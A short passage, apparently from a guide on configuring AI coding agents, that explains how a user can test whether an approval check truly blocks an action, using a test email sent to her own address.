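| "Keep reports concise" | Yes | No | Nearly everything | The instruction file |

Harmless trial requests are as useful for testing checks as for testing remembered rules, but if a check makes the agent ask first, the user should also test whether refusing stops the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action. The consultant can find out which she has by requesting a test email to her own second address, refusing approval, and seeing whether the email arrives.
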